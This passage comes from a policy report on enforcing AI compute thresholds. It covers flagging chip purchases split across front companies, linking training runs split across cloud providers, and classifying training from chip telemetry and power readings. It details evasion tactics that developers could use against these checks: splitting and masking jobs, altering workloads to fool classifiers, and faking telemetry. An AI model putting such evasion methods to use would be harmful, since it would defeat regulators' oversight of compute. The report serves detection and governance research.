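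BIS gives extra attention to data centres of 10 megawatts or more. This would not catch the three companies in the example, even if they put all their chips in one purpose-built site. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so 3,000 chips would need roughly

(3,000 ÷ 8) × 10 kW = 3,750 kW,

or under 4 megawatts before cooling.

The remaining red flags mostly concern who the buyer is. They include a customer with almost no online presence, a customer that won't disclose where its parent company is based, and a consignee whose business has no obvious need for so many chips. The last flag would have applied to the estate agency in the Tampa case. An established computer dealer like Earthmade could probably avoid all three.

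The guidance is advisory, but a seller that ignores a red flag gives prosecutors evidence of "knowledge" under export law. Morgan Lewis describes a $140 million settlement in July 2025 as the first penalty based on an exporter's "reason to know" of violations, including its awareness that they were highly probable. The firm warns that a customer's signed assurance may not resolve a red flag. It advises data centres to judge every customer by the same written criteria, but accepts that many judgements will be wrong.

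BIS published the red flags without an estimate of how many smugglers they would catch or how many honest buyers they would delay. The known cases don't provide one either, since Nvidia's checks reportedly worked in the Atlanta case and Super Micro's allegedly failed in the New York case.

### Ownership registers

A register of beneficial owners would let an investigator look up who is behind a company without relying on what the company told a seller. One search would link three companies that had truthfully filed the same owner's identity number. Egan and Heim were counting on the register that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, opened in January 2024. Most small companies formed or registered in the United States were supposed to name their owners in it.

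In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, so the Tampa company would no longer have to file. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to file, and they didn't have to name American owners.

Chip sellers lost little directly because they could never search the register, which was open to government agencies and, with the customer's permission, to banks. Investigators lost more, because they now have to look elsewhere, such as in bank records, to find out who owns a Florida company. That usually requires knowing which company to ask about, which is a serious drawback when they are trying to find the other parts of a split purchase.

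US banks still ask business customers to identify their beneficial owners under a separate rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reported in November that FinCEN wants to change that rule too, including how often banks must collect the information.

Even with a full register, owners could split their holdings to stay below the threshold. Five people with 20 percent each would all fall below the 25 percent test and would not be listed unless one exercised "substantial control", which is harder to establish than a shareholding. Nominees can also file in their own names. The allegations about Shao suggest that even an accurate register won't show that an owner has agreed to buy for someone else.

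False filings can still help investigators, because submitting one is an offence in itself and may be easier to prove than the purpose of a chip order.

### Reports from banks

Payments can reveal connections that ownership records miss. If one customer secretly pays for three companies' chips, a bank that holds all three companies' accounts might notice that they receive transfers from the same source and send similar amounts to chip distributors. It can then file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

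Morrison Foerster recommends that banks watch for payments from companies that the shipping papers don't list as the buyer or end user. For example, ALX Solutions allegedly received about $1 million from a company in China that was not among its declared customers. Morrison Foerster also recommends watching for newly formed companies that start making large international payments soon after new export controls take effect.

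Banks also have a legal reason to check their customers. According to Morgan Lewis, US export law forbids anyone from financing controlled goods while knowing of a violation connected with them, so a lender can break the law even if it never handles the chips. The law's broad definition of knowledge applies to financing too.

A buyer can make this method less effective by using a different bank for each company and sending the money through intermediaries. The bank may see only a payment to an electronics distributor, not how many chips it covers. Banks must also keep their reports confidential, so they can't warn the distributor, which might ship the chips before anyone acts. The reports are therefore more likely to help investigators later than to stop a sale.

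It is unclear how much they have helped so far, since prosecutors in the Tampa and Houston cases did not say whether a bank had reported the payments from China.

### Pooling records among competitors

The three distributors in the example could detect the split if they compared their sales, but each has reasons not to. Customer lists are trade secrets, and a large chip order can reveal a developer's plans. Privacy law may restrict sharing owners' names and home addresses. Competitors who exchange information about customers and quantities also risk breaking antitrust law, because that information would help them divide up the market.

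Egan and Heim think the antitrust problem can be solved. They point out that US competition authorities have said companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, and they suggest similar guidance for computing power. Congress could also pass a law to protect this sharing.

American banks already have such protection under a programme created by the 2001 Patriot Act, which lets them tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or fraud. Sweet (2026), in *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*, reported in June that banks may now do so in real time and for more reasons, some of them tied to customers' immigration status. The programme is a useful model for chip sellers, but it also shows that a government can later find other uses for shared records. Honest customers may be less willing to give accurate details if they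 expect that to happen.

Companies could share less information by using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other their full lists. In one version, each company scrambles its customers' identity numbers with its own secret key. The companies then exchange lists and scramble each other's values again, using a method that gives the same result in either order. Two values match only if the original numbers were the same.

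Heim and Egan would use this to show a provider only whether a customer near the threshold is also using a lot of computing power elsewhere. The basic technique finds customers who appear on both lists but doesn't add up their usage, so someone would still have to calculate the total. It also depends on good data. Three front companies with the same owner have three different company numbers, so the lists would need to include the owner's number, and even that wouldn't work if the owner used nominees. A successful match also reveals that a rival serves the same customer, which is commercially valuable information. A dishonest company could add names to its list to find out who buys from its competitor.

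Reporting to the government would avoid most of these problems. Each seller would send its customers' details and quantities to BIS, which would match the customers and add up their purchases, and no seller would learn anything about its rivals. Heim and Egan favour this one-way approach for their regional totals. BIS will already receive some of this data, because the November 2026 rule requires reports on certain chip shipments to American companies in five countries. Collecting more would require more staff and strong protection against theft. According to Morrison Foerster, Congress raised the agency's 2026 budget by 23 percent, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement.

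Collecting records from other countries is harder. In the 2024 proposal, BIS thought US cloud companies could process European customers' details under the EU's data protection law, either because the law didn't protect that information or because an exemption applied. Chinese customers may be unable to sign a contract acknowledging that US export controls apply to them. Morgan Lewis suggests instead a clause in which each side promises to give the other the accurate information it needs to comply with its own laws.

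In the longer term, Egan and Heim propose an international body modelled on those for money laundering, where 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. It would take years to build, and some countries would probably stay out to attract business. Even with partial membership, it could still detect a purchase split into a few large pieces. In the three-company example, records from any two of the distributors would show a total over the limit if someone could link the buyers.

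## Detecting a training run split across cloud accounts and providers

A customer who rents chips leaves more evidence than one who buys them, because the cloud provider bills for every hour and monitors the machines and the network. Seferis and Fist propose combining these records with the customer's identity to find a large training run that a developer has divided into smaller jobs. They support the method by reasoning through scenarios and have not yet tested it on real or simulated job records.

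### What the method assumes

The method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network speed and data traffic without looking at the customer's code.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central regulator, possibly using customer numbers instead of names.
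5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The fifth assumption defines success. Seferis and Fist accept that nobody can make a hidden run impossible. They call the method effective if a developer who stays below its thresholds would need at least three years to finish the run, because the model would be out of date by then.

The method is meant to catch all three tactics described earlier: running jobs one after another, running them side by side, and masking. Seferis and Fist think running jobs one after another is the easiest and cheapest, since only the logistics change. Their example of masking is adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like a model answering users.

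### A test in two stages

The first stage sorts individual jobs. A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise the provider checks the job's total operations, its average speed and the network speed between its machines against a threshold for each. A job that reaches all three thresholds is "training", and one that reaches one or two is "potentially training". A job that reaches none is "non-training", and the provider leaves it out of later stages.

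The second stage groups one customer's remaining jobs, including those booked for the future, and adds up each group. A group can consist of jobs that follow one another, jobs that overlap in time and exchange more than a set amount of data, or a mixture of both. If any group reaches the threshold for total operations or for average speed, the result is "to-be-inspected". Otherwise it is "benign".

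| Threshold | How Seferis and Fist would set it | Value for a 10²⁶ rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations, single job | A few orders of magnitude below the legal threshold | 10²⁴ |
| Total operations, group of jobs | At the legal threshold | 10²⁶ |
| Average speed | So low that a leading model would take three to four years | About 10¹⁸ per second |
| Network speed between machines | At the speed of the best current links between chips | Not given |
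| Data exchanged between jobs | Model size times number of updates, less a few orders of magnitude | Not given |

The single-job threshold is low because a hundred jobs of 10²⁴ operations add up to 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist don't calculate the speed threshold, but it follows from their rule. For three years it is

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

or about 1,070 H100s at full speed. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, the same calculation gives only 107 H100s, which fit in 14 ordinary servers.

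The speed test has no minimum duration, so as written it would trigger an inspection of a customer who rented 1,100 H100s for one afternoon. Also requiring a minimum total number of operations would avoid this, since those chips would need about 11 days at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The method also adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether one continues the work of another. A company that used 500 H100s to run a chatbot could reach 10²⁵ operations in about eight months without training anything.

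Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and they expect few customers to be large enough to need inspecting. That expectation is plausible for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but much less plausible for 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The same run split in two ways

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations over 180 days, which takes about 7,800 H100s at full speed. It first considers four consecutive jobs of 45 days, each with a different provider. Each job comes to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the legal threshold. But its average speed is

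3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (45 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

about seven times the speed threshold. The first job alone would therefore lead to an inspection, and adding up all four would also put the total over 10²⁶.

The developer gains nothing by splitting the run this way, because each job needs as many chips as the whole run. For this reason, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers record computing speed as well as total operations.

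The developer could instead run ten jobs side by side for the full 180 days, with 780 H100s each. Every job would perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at an average speed of

1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (180 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second,

which is below the speed threshold. The jobs are large enough to remain in the second stage, but the method adds them together only if records show that they exchange enough data.

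### Linking jobs through their traffic

A cloud provider can already identify which chips in its own network are working together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei's cloud business has used since October 2024 to diagnose slow training jobs. The system uses network switches' records of which machines sent data to which, when and how much, and doesn't need access to customers' code.

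The system groups any two chips that communicate, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. In a test on 2,880 chips, it identified 19 separate training jobs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed these jobs with the teams running them.

None of those teams was trying to hide a job, and all the traffic crossed switches that one company controlled. Jobs at different providers communicate over the internet, where each provider sees only its own end. Grouping everything that communicates over the internet would also put unrelated customers together, because they download software and data from the same popular services.

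Seferis and Fist rely on the amount of data. They argue that even if a developer cut communication a thousandfold, the remaining traffic would be large enough to detect. Newer methods can cut it further. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes (GB), and training takes 200,000 steps. If each site sent a full update after every step, it would send

800 GB × 200,000 = 160 million GB.

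A data threshold a thousand times lower would be 160,000 GB. In one run that Rahman models, sites exchange results only every 19 steps and compress them 150-fold, which cuts traffic by a factor of 2,850. In this example, each site would then send about 56,000 GB, roughly a third of the lower threshold.

A lower threshold would catch that run but would also flag a lot of ordinary copying. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of training text take up 60,000 GB, so a developer that moved its text from one cloud to another would send about as much data as one site in the split run.

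Timing could help tell the two apart, since a developer copies a data set once but a split run exchanges updates repeatedly. Seferis and Fist expect these exchanges to come at regular, recognisable intervals. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because sites in INTELLECT-1, the volunteer project mentioned earlier, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so most one-minute samples would have missed the exchange. They add that a developer could lengthen the interval to obscure the pattern.

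Rahman considers monitoring by internet companies very weak, because a developer can vary the traffic without slowing the training and send it through intermediate servers. Cloud providers are better placed to detect a split run because they can match traffic to particular rented machines. Seferis and Fist note that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so they would treat any job that looks like training but exchanges such data as suspicious. This rule is less safe now that companies train across several data centres for ordinary reasons. It also depends on each provider recognising training reliably, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

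A regulator that knows who the customers are hardly needs the traffic test. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any single job. If one customer number covered all ten jobs in the example, the regulator could add them up and get 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Traffic records matter most when the jobs belong to ten companies that appear unrelated. But the method as written examines one customer at a time, so it would never compare those jobs. Seferis and Fist could extend the second stage to compare different customers' jobs. Providers would then have to share where their customers' traffic goes, which is more sensitive than totals.

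### Finding enough providers

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a leading training run among providers is hard in itself. They assume that regulators set the threshold slightly above the largest existing models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much computing power. To keep every piece below the threshold, a developer would need more than ten providers. Each provider would need a lot of spare hardware, and the developer would have to rent it all without anyone noticing.

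One estimate is that 10²⁶ operations take 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. Using the H100's 16-bit peak speed in the same calculation lowers the number to about 38,000, but few companies could spare even that many.

The argument is strongest for a developer aiming far above the threshold. A developer that wants 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations can keep each piece below 10²⁶ by splitting the run in two. Training for a year instead of 90 days requires a quarter as many chips. If front companies can open several accounts with the same provider, the developer doesn't need a different provider for each piece.

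Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This concentration supports the assumption that few companies could host an entire leading training run.

At the same time, customers have many more small providers to choose from. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) counted 209 companies renting out AI chips, up from 124 in October 2024. Revenue at these newer, AI-focused clouds more than tripled in a year, reaching $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026).

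Many of the 209 are probably too small to matter, but a provider needs only 780 H100s to host one of the ten pieces in the example. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of capable providers isn't important, but a regulator would find it much harder to collect consistent reports from dozens of companies than from ten.

Providers also rent from one another. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents computing power from smaller clouds and passes some of it on to its own customers. The company that knows the customer may therefore not run the machines, so a regulator would have to combine both companies' records without counting the same chips twice.

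Heim and colleagues also expected a split run to perform poorly. But Kryś and colleagues concluded that rare communication makes parallel splitting more feasible, which weakens that point. In their example, a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60 seconds. Chips spend about 6 percent of their time computing if they exchange results after every step, and 97 percent if they do so every 500 steps. Exchanging results less often therefore makes a split run more practical and also gives investigators fewer exchanges to detect.

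Seferis and Fist doubt that these methods will scale, but their evidence is old. They cite experiments with four sites of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, has since been trained over ordinary internet connections.

They concede that their method would fail if the pieces could train almost independently. Their example is training the specialised parts of a model separately and combining them at the end, which researchers had tried only on a small scale. They suggest that governments follow this research closely, and that chips might eventually have to produce proof of what they had computed.

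Kryś and colleagues recommend the method as a source of concrete proposals but warn that work on customer checks and job monitoring is progressing too slowly.

### Developers with their own hardware

The method needs a provider that is independent of the developer. Most leading AI developers still don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Google and Meta, however, develop models and own large numbers of chips. Among developers that aren't large cloud companies, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tracks only xAI as an owner. More developers may become owners. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's AI chips in 2026.

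When a cloud provider is also the developer, its own employees count the operations it would have to report. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, but they acknowledge that such a company has an incentive to report falsely. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protection and closer supervision for these companies, like the supervision of industrial companies that run their own banks.

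A developer can also combine its own chips with rented ones. If it does half of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in its own data centre, the cloud providers' records will show at most 6 × 10²⁵ operations, even if the providers report honestly. The speed test might still detect the rented half, but only if the developer hasn't divided it further.

A regulator could partly check a company's reports of its computing use by comparing them with outside estimates and looking for large gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, whether or not they own it. Such estimates wouldn't reveal an individual training run or a developer that nobody tracks.

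### Records, identities and reports

The assumption about technical records has the best support of the five. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often already collected the necessary measurements. Customers have almost no way to falsify billing records, which show how many chips they rented and for how long. The method's two most important numbers, total operations and average speed, can come from these records. Customers can alter their patterns of network use and power consumption, but this would probably slow their training.

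Customers can more easily falsify their identities. Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers must already verify customers and keep their details. But a 2024 US proposal to require this never became law, and providers' own checks vary.

The assumption about shared reports is the furthest from being met, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge. No regulator collects job records from all the large providers, and the 10²⁶ reporting rule they use as an example comes from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. Until one does, each provider could apply the method only to its own customers. This would catch the four consecutive jobs in the example, because each one is too fast by itself, but miss the ten parallel ones.

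### How long a developer will wait

The longer a developer is willing to wait, the fewer parallel pieces it needs to stay below the speed threshold. Rahman's limit on useful training time, about four and a half months at current rates of progress, comes from the formula

T = 1 ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods and of spending on training. Beyond that point, a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake the first one. At recent rates the three have been growing 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year. As continuous rates these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, so

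T = 1 ÷ 2.66 ≈ 0.38 years.

For a developer trying to keep up with the leaders, the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow is therefore generous.

The table shows how many equal, parallel jobs would keep each one below the three-year speed threshold, for a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations.

| Length of the run | Source of the figure | Jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Typical large run, according to Seferis and Fist | 11 |
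| 4.5 months | Rahman's limit at recent growth rates | 8 |
| 18 months | Seferis and Fist's limit | 3 |
| 740 days | Rahman's limit under the draft treaty | 2 |

Rapid AI progress helps the regulator because a developer in a hurry has to split the run among more accounts. If a treaty slowed progress, a developer could train more slowly, and two accounts would be enough to avoid detection unless the regulator lowered the speed threshold or linked the jobs in another way.

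Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, and they recommend revising the thresholds regularly. If a regulator lowered the 10²⁶ threshold at that rate, the matching speed threshold would drop from 1,070 H100s to about 360 after one year and 120 after two. Each reduction would increase the number of ordinary customers to inspect.

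## Telling training from other computing by measurement

The test that Seferis and Fist propose can flag a company that only runs a popular chatbot. Workload classification means working out from measurements what job the chips are doing. A provider that could recognise training this way would leave the chatbot out when adding up jobs, but it would also leave out any part of a split training run that it mistook for something else.

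In the earlier example, ten parallel jobs use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations each. Eight of them total 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under a threshold of 10²⁶, so a regulator has to recognise at least nine as training. If it has an independent 98.9 percent chance of recognising each job, it has a 99.5 percent chance of recognising at least nine. That falls to 62 percent if the chance per job is 87 percent, and to 0.3 percent if it is 43 percent. The three per-job rates come from tests by Rahman and Tajdari. In practice, a developer would probably disguise all ten jobs in the same way, so a detector would tend to catch all of them or none.

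A game-theoretic analysis by the US research organisation RAND found that monitoring FLOP thresholds alone may miss training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that RAND suggests another signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. This would separate AI from other computing better than it separates training from inference (running a finished model), since training and inference both consist largely of that arithmetic.

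### The rhythm of training

Each training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that computes how each parameter contributed to the error, and an update of the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses about three times as much energy per token.

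Chips in a large cluster use less power while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a training cycle that repeats about once a second. Power is high for 55 to 80 percent of the cycle, then drops by about 30 percent. A system answering users lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The pattern over time matters because average levels can mislead. On one H100 model, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference setups and found that 101 had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

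Researchers have become more optimistic about this kind of detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought classifying jobs by power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited 95 percent accuracy in cooperative clouds, but found no systematic tests against disguised jobs and no published false-alarm rates for power monitoring. Three studies have since provided some of these tests and false-alarm rates.

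### Three ways to measure it

In June, Rahman and Tajdari tested telemetry, the readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None reveals the customer's code or data. They did 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other jobs such as video processing. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise training.

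The classifier was at least 99 percent accurate on undisguised jobs run on chip models it was not trained on, so a provider might not need a new classifier for each generation of chips. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, and none of the inference jobs served many users at once.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured side channels from outside the chip. Side channels are physical traces of computing, such as heat or a magnetic field. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. Their September study used 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The parameter update was the most recognisable part of training, because the chip is quieter while it waits for data from memory.

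This fast sampling may be unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95 percent with only one reading in 256. A bigger concern is that the recordings may not closely resemble real use. The inference jobs processed prompts but never generated text. Every training recording included at least one complete update, but a very large model might not complete one in the five seconds each recording lasted.

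The October study by Kimpson and colleagues concerns a single power meter for a whole data centre. They had no measurements from such a site, so they simulated its power use. Their detector looks for the once-a-second cycle, which can speed up or slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame, and searches for the best path through them:

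score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps taken) ÷ number of frames.

Subtracting the steps means that a slowly drifting rhythm scores higher than random peaks that jump about. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The new detector found all the perfectly steady runs and all the runs with moderate drift, while a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of the steady runs but only 23 percent of the drifting ones. The new detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

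| | Chip telemetry | Probe on the power cable | Data-centre meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 930 ordinary and 680 altered recordings from one chip | Simulations, 200 of each kind per test |
| Time for one decision | 5 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
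| Ordinary jobs | 98.2% accuracy; 98.9% of training detected, 3.06% false alarms | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |
| Hardest alteration | 43% detected if unfamiliar | 48–88% detected if unfamiliar; at least 98% with an added rule | 27% of five-minute windows detected |

### When developers alter the job

All three studies also tested training that the researchers had altered to look like something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new alterations and then retrained the classifier on them. For some alterations, a classifier trained only on ordinary jobs recognised just 0 to 6 percent of the altered jobs. After training on examples of an alteration, it detected that alteration every time.

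Testing the classifier on alterations it has never seen is more realistic. When each of 20 families of alterations was left out of the training examples in turn, detection averaged 92 percent, though it was below 90 percent for five families. The lowest result, 43 percent, was for a family that the researchers designed after studying the previous version of the classifier. The next lowest, 59 percent, was for a much simpler alteration from the first round. The 43 percent result gives a regulator reason to keep its classifier secret, although secrecy would make it harder for a customer to challenge a mistaken result.

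Altered jobs that used several chips were easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or more, because the chips also had to exchange data. This is encouraging for large training runs, but the chips tested were all in one machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that classification becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers, and none of the three studies tested a run split between sites.

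Gargiulo and Kulp tried four alterations. Their detector recognised three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even though they were new to it, but was much less reliable on the fourth. They then added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during an update, which raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. They designed the rule with that alteration in mind, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new alteration. The rule also produced some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to tune it.

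An altered job takes the developer more time or computing power. In the September study, the alterations cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of alteration at various strengths and still detected at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of 46 settings. The variant that was hardest to detect, which they tested separately, did not slow the chips but made each operation less useful. With this variant, a small model needed 93 percent more training to reach the same quality, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned its settings.

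As with training on scattered hardware, the extra operations count towards legal thresholds. A developer that wanted to match an ordinary 10²⁵ FLOP run would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud provider would see the extra chip-hours on the bill even if it did not recognise the training. The model in this test had only 30 million parameters, though, and the overhead could be quite different for a leading model.

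### False alarms

A 3 percent false-alarm rate is harder to live with when most jobs are innocent. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari report, it would correctly flag about

50 × 0.989 ≈ 49

and wrongly flag

950 × 0.0306 ≈ 29.

More than a third of the flags would be wrong. Fewer than 3 percent were wrong in the study, mainly because most of the runs in its sample were training.

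Repeated checks produce more false alarms. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so an honest job with a 3.06 percent chance of a false alarm in each would set off about 88 a day. A provider can act on fewer false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging training, though it would then miss more real training, or by waiting for several alarms before it acts.

Some false alarms would recur no matter how long the provider waited. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. An inspector would need other evidence to clear a customer running such a load. The detector also flags permitted training, such as fine-tuning, and cannot show whether a training job is part of a larger run.

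### Detection over hours and days

A detector that usually misses a single five-minute window can still catch a run that lasts for weeks. The hardest alteration in the October study hid training in 73 percent of windows, leaving a 27 percent chance of detection in each. If windows were independent, the chance of at least one detection in an hour would be

1 − 0.73¹² ≈ 98 percent.

One alarm is too little evidence, though. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window, an honest site has an 11 percent chance of at least one alarm in an hour and a 94 percent chance in a day. The verifier has to wait for more alarms than chance would produce.

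The table illustrates this for a verifier who will accept falsely accusing no more than one honest site in a thousand. The middle columns assume that windows are independent. The last column gives the share of simulated runs that Kimpson and colleagues flagged with a somewhat different test, set to about the same false-alarm rate.

| Time | Alarms needed | Chance if the detector finds 27% of windows | Chance if it finds 2% | Runs flagged in the study |
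|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 of 12 | 67% | 0.2% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 5 of 72 | Over 99.9% | 1.5% | 75% |
| 1 day | 10 of 288 | Over 99.9% | 7% | 87% |

In the simulation, 13 percent of runs went undetected for a whole day. If every window had the same 27 percent chance of detection, almost no run would go undetected for six hours, but the 27 percent was an average over very different runs. Each run kept the same basic rhythm and background all day, so whatever hid it in one window tended to hide it in the next. The detector found some runs in nearly every window, but found 15 of the 200 in 2 percent of windows or fewer, close to the false alarm rate.

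Running the test longer helps only if a run sets off alarms more often than an honest site does. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, and the test would not have flagged them however long it continued. Another alteration hid 55 percent of windows, but even its best-hidden runs set off alarms several times as often as an honest site. The test flagged 68 percent of those runs within an hour and all of them within six hours.

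The same reasoning applies to a training run split between sites. Ten meters at ten sites provide ten times as many measurement windows, but if the developer alters the run the same way at every site, that alteration may hide it from all ten meters. A second kind of measurement would probably help more than another meter of the same kind, because whatever hides the run from one may not hide it from the other.

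### Small jobs in large buildings

A meter for a whole data centre works best when one job dominates the building. The simulated training run usually accounted for 90 percent of the computing load, and the lowest share that Kimpson and colleagues tested was 20 percent. One of the ten pieces in the earlier example uses 780 H100s, which draw about

(780 ÷ 8) × 10 kW = 975 kW,

or roughly one megawatt before cooling. In a 100-megawatt data centre, that is only 1 percent of the load. A verifier looking for split runs would therefore probably need meters on individual racks or on each tenant's power supply.

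Even a clear sign of training doesn't reveal how much took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within a site's measured energy use. The energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. If honest work could plausibly have used more energy than it did, the operator can spend the difference on undeclared work. Roughly,

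hidden operations = (spare energy in declared work + spare energy in cooling and idle time) ÷ energy per hidden operation,

up to the limit of what the chips have time to do.

On A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. This upper limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. It is a worst case, but an actual schedule hid at least 41 percent in testing. With the tightest restrictions, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

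Suppose the same percentages applied to 758 H100s, the most that fit under the November 2026 threshold. At full speed, those chips can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Hiding 41 percent of those operations would conceal 9.7 × 10²⁴, almost enough to reach the EU's threshold, while hiding 5.9 percent would conceal only 1.4 × 10²⁴.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre instead show that it had too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run. It would keep a record of what its chips did and let inspectors verify parts of it. For split runs, someone would still have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites, since each site's remainder could be small.

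### Who has to cooperate

Measurement is easiest when the suspect rents the chips. The tenant controls only its own software, so the cloud provider can read telemetry from the underlying machine without the tenant's help. The provider also knows how many chips the tenant is using, so it doesn't need to estimate the size of the job from power use.

Much of that advantage disappears when the site owner is the one evading the rules.

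| Method | Who must cooperate | What is lost if the site owner is the evader |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | The cloud provider | The readings, because the owner can invent them or replay old ones |
| Probe on the power cable | The site owner, who must give inspectors access to the servers | Easy access; the readings remain useful if nobody can tamper with the probe |
| Data-centre meter | The site owner, who must accept a sealed meter | Control over everything behind the meter, including equipment that smooths the power supply |

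To prevent an owner from falsifying telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari would require protected readings on the chip, a signed channel to carry them, and a check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Without these, an owner could send readings from an innocent job, so the 98.2 percent accuracy means little. The companion paper on hidden work says the necessary protections do not yet exist.

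External instruments avoid this problem but are harder to deploy. Putting a probe on every chip would take 780 probes for one piece of the ten-way split, though inspectors could test a random sample. A single meter for the whole site is much simpler. However, data centres may install energy storage to protect the grid from sudden changes in demand, and this can also smooth out the rhythm of training's power use. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself.

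A company that owns its chips but rents space in someone else's building falls between these cases. The building's operator can't read the chips' telemetry, but it usually controls the power supply and could meter it without the company's help. Such metering would be useful against front companies that buy chips separately and install them in ordinary commercial data centres.

Using two kinds of measurement also makes it riskier to falsify readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared one chip's reported power with readings from a cheap meter at the wall socket. For ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the rest of the computer added about 68 to 80 watts. For some of the altered jobs, it added 180 to 230 watts, because those jobs made the main processor work harder. This extra power appeared only in the wall meter's readings.

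## Tracking chips after sale with registers, location checks and inspections

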